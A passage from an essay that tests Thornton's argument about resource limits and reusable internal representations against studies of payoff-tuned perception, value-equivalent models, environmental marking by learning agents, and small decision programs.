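The proof assumes that all tasks share one way of perceiving, which is part of what Thornton's argument is supposed to explain. An animal could instead have a separate sense for each goal, tuned to that goal's payoffs. At the rates set in the game, each of these senses uses about 5.2c. A shared accurate sense uses 19.9c, plus 1.3c for each goal to store its payoff curve, so it uses less in total once the animal has six or more goals.

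Payoff-tuned perception challenges Thornton's assumption that the parts behind one behaviour are suitable for another. A detector for "a bad amount to drink" doesn't make the distinction that bathing needs, so there may be nothing worth reusing even though both behaviours depend on the same water. Payoff-tuned perception doesn't challenge his claim that sharing saves resources, and with enough goals, that saving is a reason to have a more accurate detector that those goals can share.

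### Models that preserve only value

An agent that plans ahead can similarly leave details out of its internal model. Grimm and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity needs to give the right values but may be wrong about everything else. The value of a place is the total reward the agent can expect from there on.

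Suppose the dog gets a reward of 10 at its water bowl in the kitchen, and each door on the way reduces the value by a tenth. The hall is worth 9, and the study and the bedroom, which both open off it, are each worth 8.1. In both rooms the dog should go out to the hall. Its model can merge them into a single "room off the hall" without affecting any decision, although they differ in size, smell and furniture. If someone starts leaving biscuits in the bedroom, the merged model no longer works.

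This merged model is still a coarser copy of the house. Value equivalence also allows models that are simply false. Let p(s′) be the true probability that an action leads to place s′, and p̃(s′) the probability in the model. If the immediate rewards are also right, the model is equivalent for that action as long as

Σ p̃(s′) v(s′) = Σ p(s′) v(s′)

for every assignment of values v in a chosen set. Suppose that when the dog scratches at the back door, someone lets it into the kitchen half the time and into the garden the other half. The dog's model, however, predicts that it will always end up in the hall:

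| | Kitchen | Garden | Hall | True expected value of scratching | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wants to play | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the dog is only ever thirsty, the false model gives exactly the right value, but it fails once the dog also wants to play. With three places, only the true probabilities give the right values for both goals. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds ways of acting and assignments of value, until only the true model remains. A limited model can therefore stay false as long as it gives the right values for the agent's goals.

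This challenges Thornton's claim that reuse works only if the internal connections follow the external ones. The dog could use its prediction about the back door in a hundred different plans for getting water, and each plan would get the right value even though the prediction connects the door to the wrong room. It doesn't affect his claims that composite situations exist and that sharing takes fewer resources than duplication. The challenge weakens as the agent's repertoire of goals grows, because a false connection has to give the right value for each new goal too.

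### Marks left in the world

Some animals reduce what they have to remember by changing their surroundings. Wood mice put down leaves or twigs as reference points while looking for food, and red foxes use urine to mark food stores they have emptied. This goes beyond Brooks's advice to rely on sensing, because the animals also add to what they can sense.

Chandrasekharan and Stewart, in *The Origin of Epistemic Structures and Proto-representations*, simulated how such a habit could begin. They placed ten agents on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges joined. The agents had to travel from home to a target and back as often as possible. At each step, an agent could move at random, move towards the nearby square that seemed most like home, or move towards the one that seemed most like the target. It could also stand still and make its current square a little more home-like or target-like. These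 marks spread to neighbouring squares and faded over time.

The agents had no plan and didn't know what the marks were for. Each responded only to its current readings: how home-like and target-like its square was, whether it had already reached the target, and how long ago it had last made a mark. These readings had 192 possible combinations. The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Every step brought a penalty of 1, which stood for tiredness, unless it completed a trip.

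After 1,000 steps, agents that could leave marks completed trips about twice as fast as agents that could not:

| | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trip by the end | About 150 | About 300 |
| Time spent making marks | 58% | None |
| Time spent moving at random | 10% | 32% |

They were slightly slower at first but saved time overall, even though they spent more than half their time standing still. Part of the gain may come from sharing, because each agent's marks could also guide the other nine. The researchers also evolved agents whose behaviour was fixed for life. Over a few hundred generations, the average rose from 0.07 to 1.9 trips per 100 steps.

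Whether the agents learned to make marks depended on how they perceived and moved. Stewart and Chandrasekharan report in *Simple Agents Learning to Add Useful Structures to the World* that agents with richer senses and simpler movements, such as turning left or going forward, never learned to do it. Removing any one sensor, or one of the two types of mark, took away most of the benefit.

Chandrasekharan and Stewart then used the same learning process to explain internal traces. This time a single agent could move directly towards home or the target, but it received no information about which to head for next. It could sense whether it was at home or at the target, and what its memory contained. It could store a 0 or a 1 in memory instead of marking a square, and this also took a step.

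The researchers' first version of the memory was a single bit, which would have been enough in principle, since the agent could have set it to 1 at the target and back to 0 at home. But every variation of this design failed, apparently because a single wrong entry made the memory useless. The version that worked used a small neural network. Like marks on the ground, each entry changed the memory only slightly and was tied to the situation in which the agent made it. Agents with this memory spent 22% of their time storing values and, after a slow start, did better than agents without it.

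Here too, learning could not find the smallest design. The successful memory mirrored very little of the environment. It tracked whether the agent was on its way out or back, but contained no map of the grid.

These experiments don't show that a shortage of internal parts drives agents to leave marks. The agents saved time, and none of them could choose between marking the world and storing something inside. Marking even required more internal storage, because the agent had to learn the value of five actions instead of three in each of the 192 situations. A better test would let the same agent do both and then restrict its memory.

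An agent may not need the parts inside it at all, which challenges Thornton's argument. Suppose the soldier's comrades put up a red flag wherever they see tanks and infantry together. He can then flee from the flag without combining any detectors, much like the animal that flees from a scent. But someone has to recognise the ambush before putting up the flag, so the detectors may just be in a different soldier. If he has to put up the flags himself, he still needs detectors for tanks and infantry, and reusing the ones that trigger freezing and attacking would save resources.

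### Many small programs

Even when an agent has to do everything internally, limited memory may allow many different solutions. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, listed every distinct strategy of a certain size for a task in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports that sometimes provide a reward. The better port has a 55% chance of providing a reward and the other has a 5% chance, and at each step there is a 5% chance that they swap.

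An ideal animal would track the exact probability that the left port is better, update it after every choice and go to whichever port is more likely to be better. This takes unlimited memory. Ma and Hermundstad instead considered small programs with up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to try and which state to enter next, depending on whether the animal gets a reward. In the simplest sensible program, which has two states, the animal stays at a port after a reward and switches after no reward.

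Four states are enough for a rough version of the ideal animal's probability:

| Internal state | Port to try | State after a reward | State after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in left | Left | Confident in left | Unsure, leaning left |
| Unsure, leaning left | Left | Confident in left | Unsure, leaning right |
| Unsure, leaning right | Right | Confident in right | Unsure, leaning left |
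| Confident in right | Right | Confident in right | Unsure, leaning right |

At these odds, random choices bring a reward 30% of the time. The two-state program raises this to about 38% and the four-state program to about 43%. An animal that always knew which port was better would be rewarded 55% of the time. The four-state program mirrors a feature of the environment, because its states form a line from strong evidence for one port to strong evidence for the other.

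Ma and Hermundstad found 268,536 distinct programs with up to five states. They counted 4,230 of these as good because they did better than the two-state program. Only 58 of the good programs could be derived by dividing the ideal animal's probability into steps. In the others, no ordering of the states gives a clear scale of confidence. The share of good programs with the ideal structure shrank further as the researchers allowed more states.

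Most good programs were hard to distinguish from other good programs by their behaviour, although their internal structures differed. About one in eight had distinctive behaviour that also clearly differed from that of the programs based on the ideal animal. An evolving population could reach many of these designs, because nearly all the good programs are connected by single changes, such as redirecting one transition. An evolutionary search found most of the good programs after examining a small fraction of all the programs.

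This evidence calls for caution because "good" is a low standard. A five-state program counts as good even if it barely beats a two-state program, and a penalty on each state might rule it out. The count shows how many structures work reasonably well, but gives little indication of which is best for a given amount of memory. The researchers also chose odds that left a large gap between the two-state program and the ideal. When the ports swap much more often, the two-state program leaves little room for improvement, and the number of good programs falls sharply.

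The enumeration challenges Thornton's inference from scarce resources to a particular kind of design. If thousands of structures are good enough, an agent with limited memory may end up with any of them, and what it starts with may matter more than which structure uses the fewest resources. But the task involves a single choice, with no composite situations and no second behaviour that could share a part, so the results don't show whether reuse saves resources or whether it must follow the composition of the environment. Ma and Hermundstad suggest that strategies which look inferior on one task might do well across several, and that studying many tasks together could identify the components that help a strategy generalise. Enumerating programs across many tasks could show how many of the small ones remain good enough as tasks are added, and whether those programs share parts that match what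 the tasks have in common.
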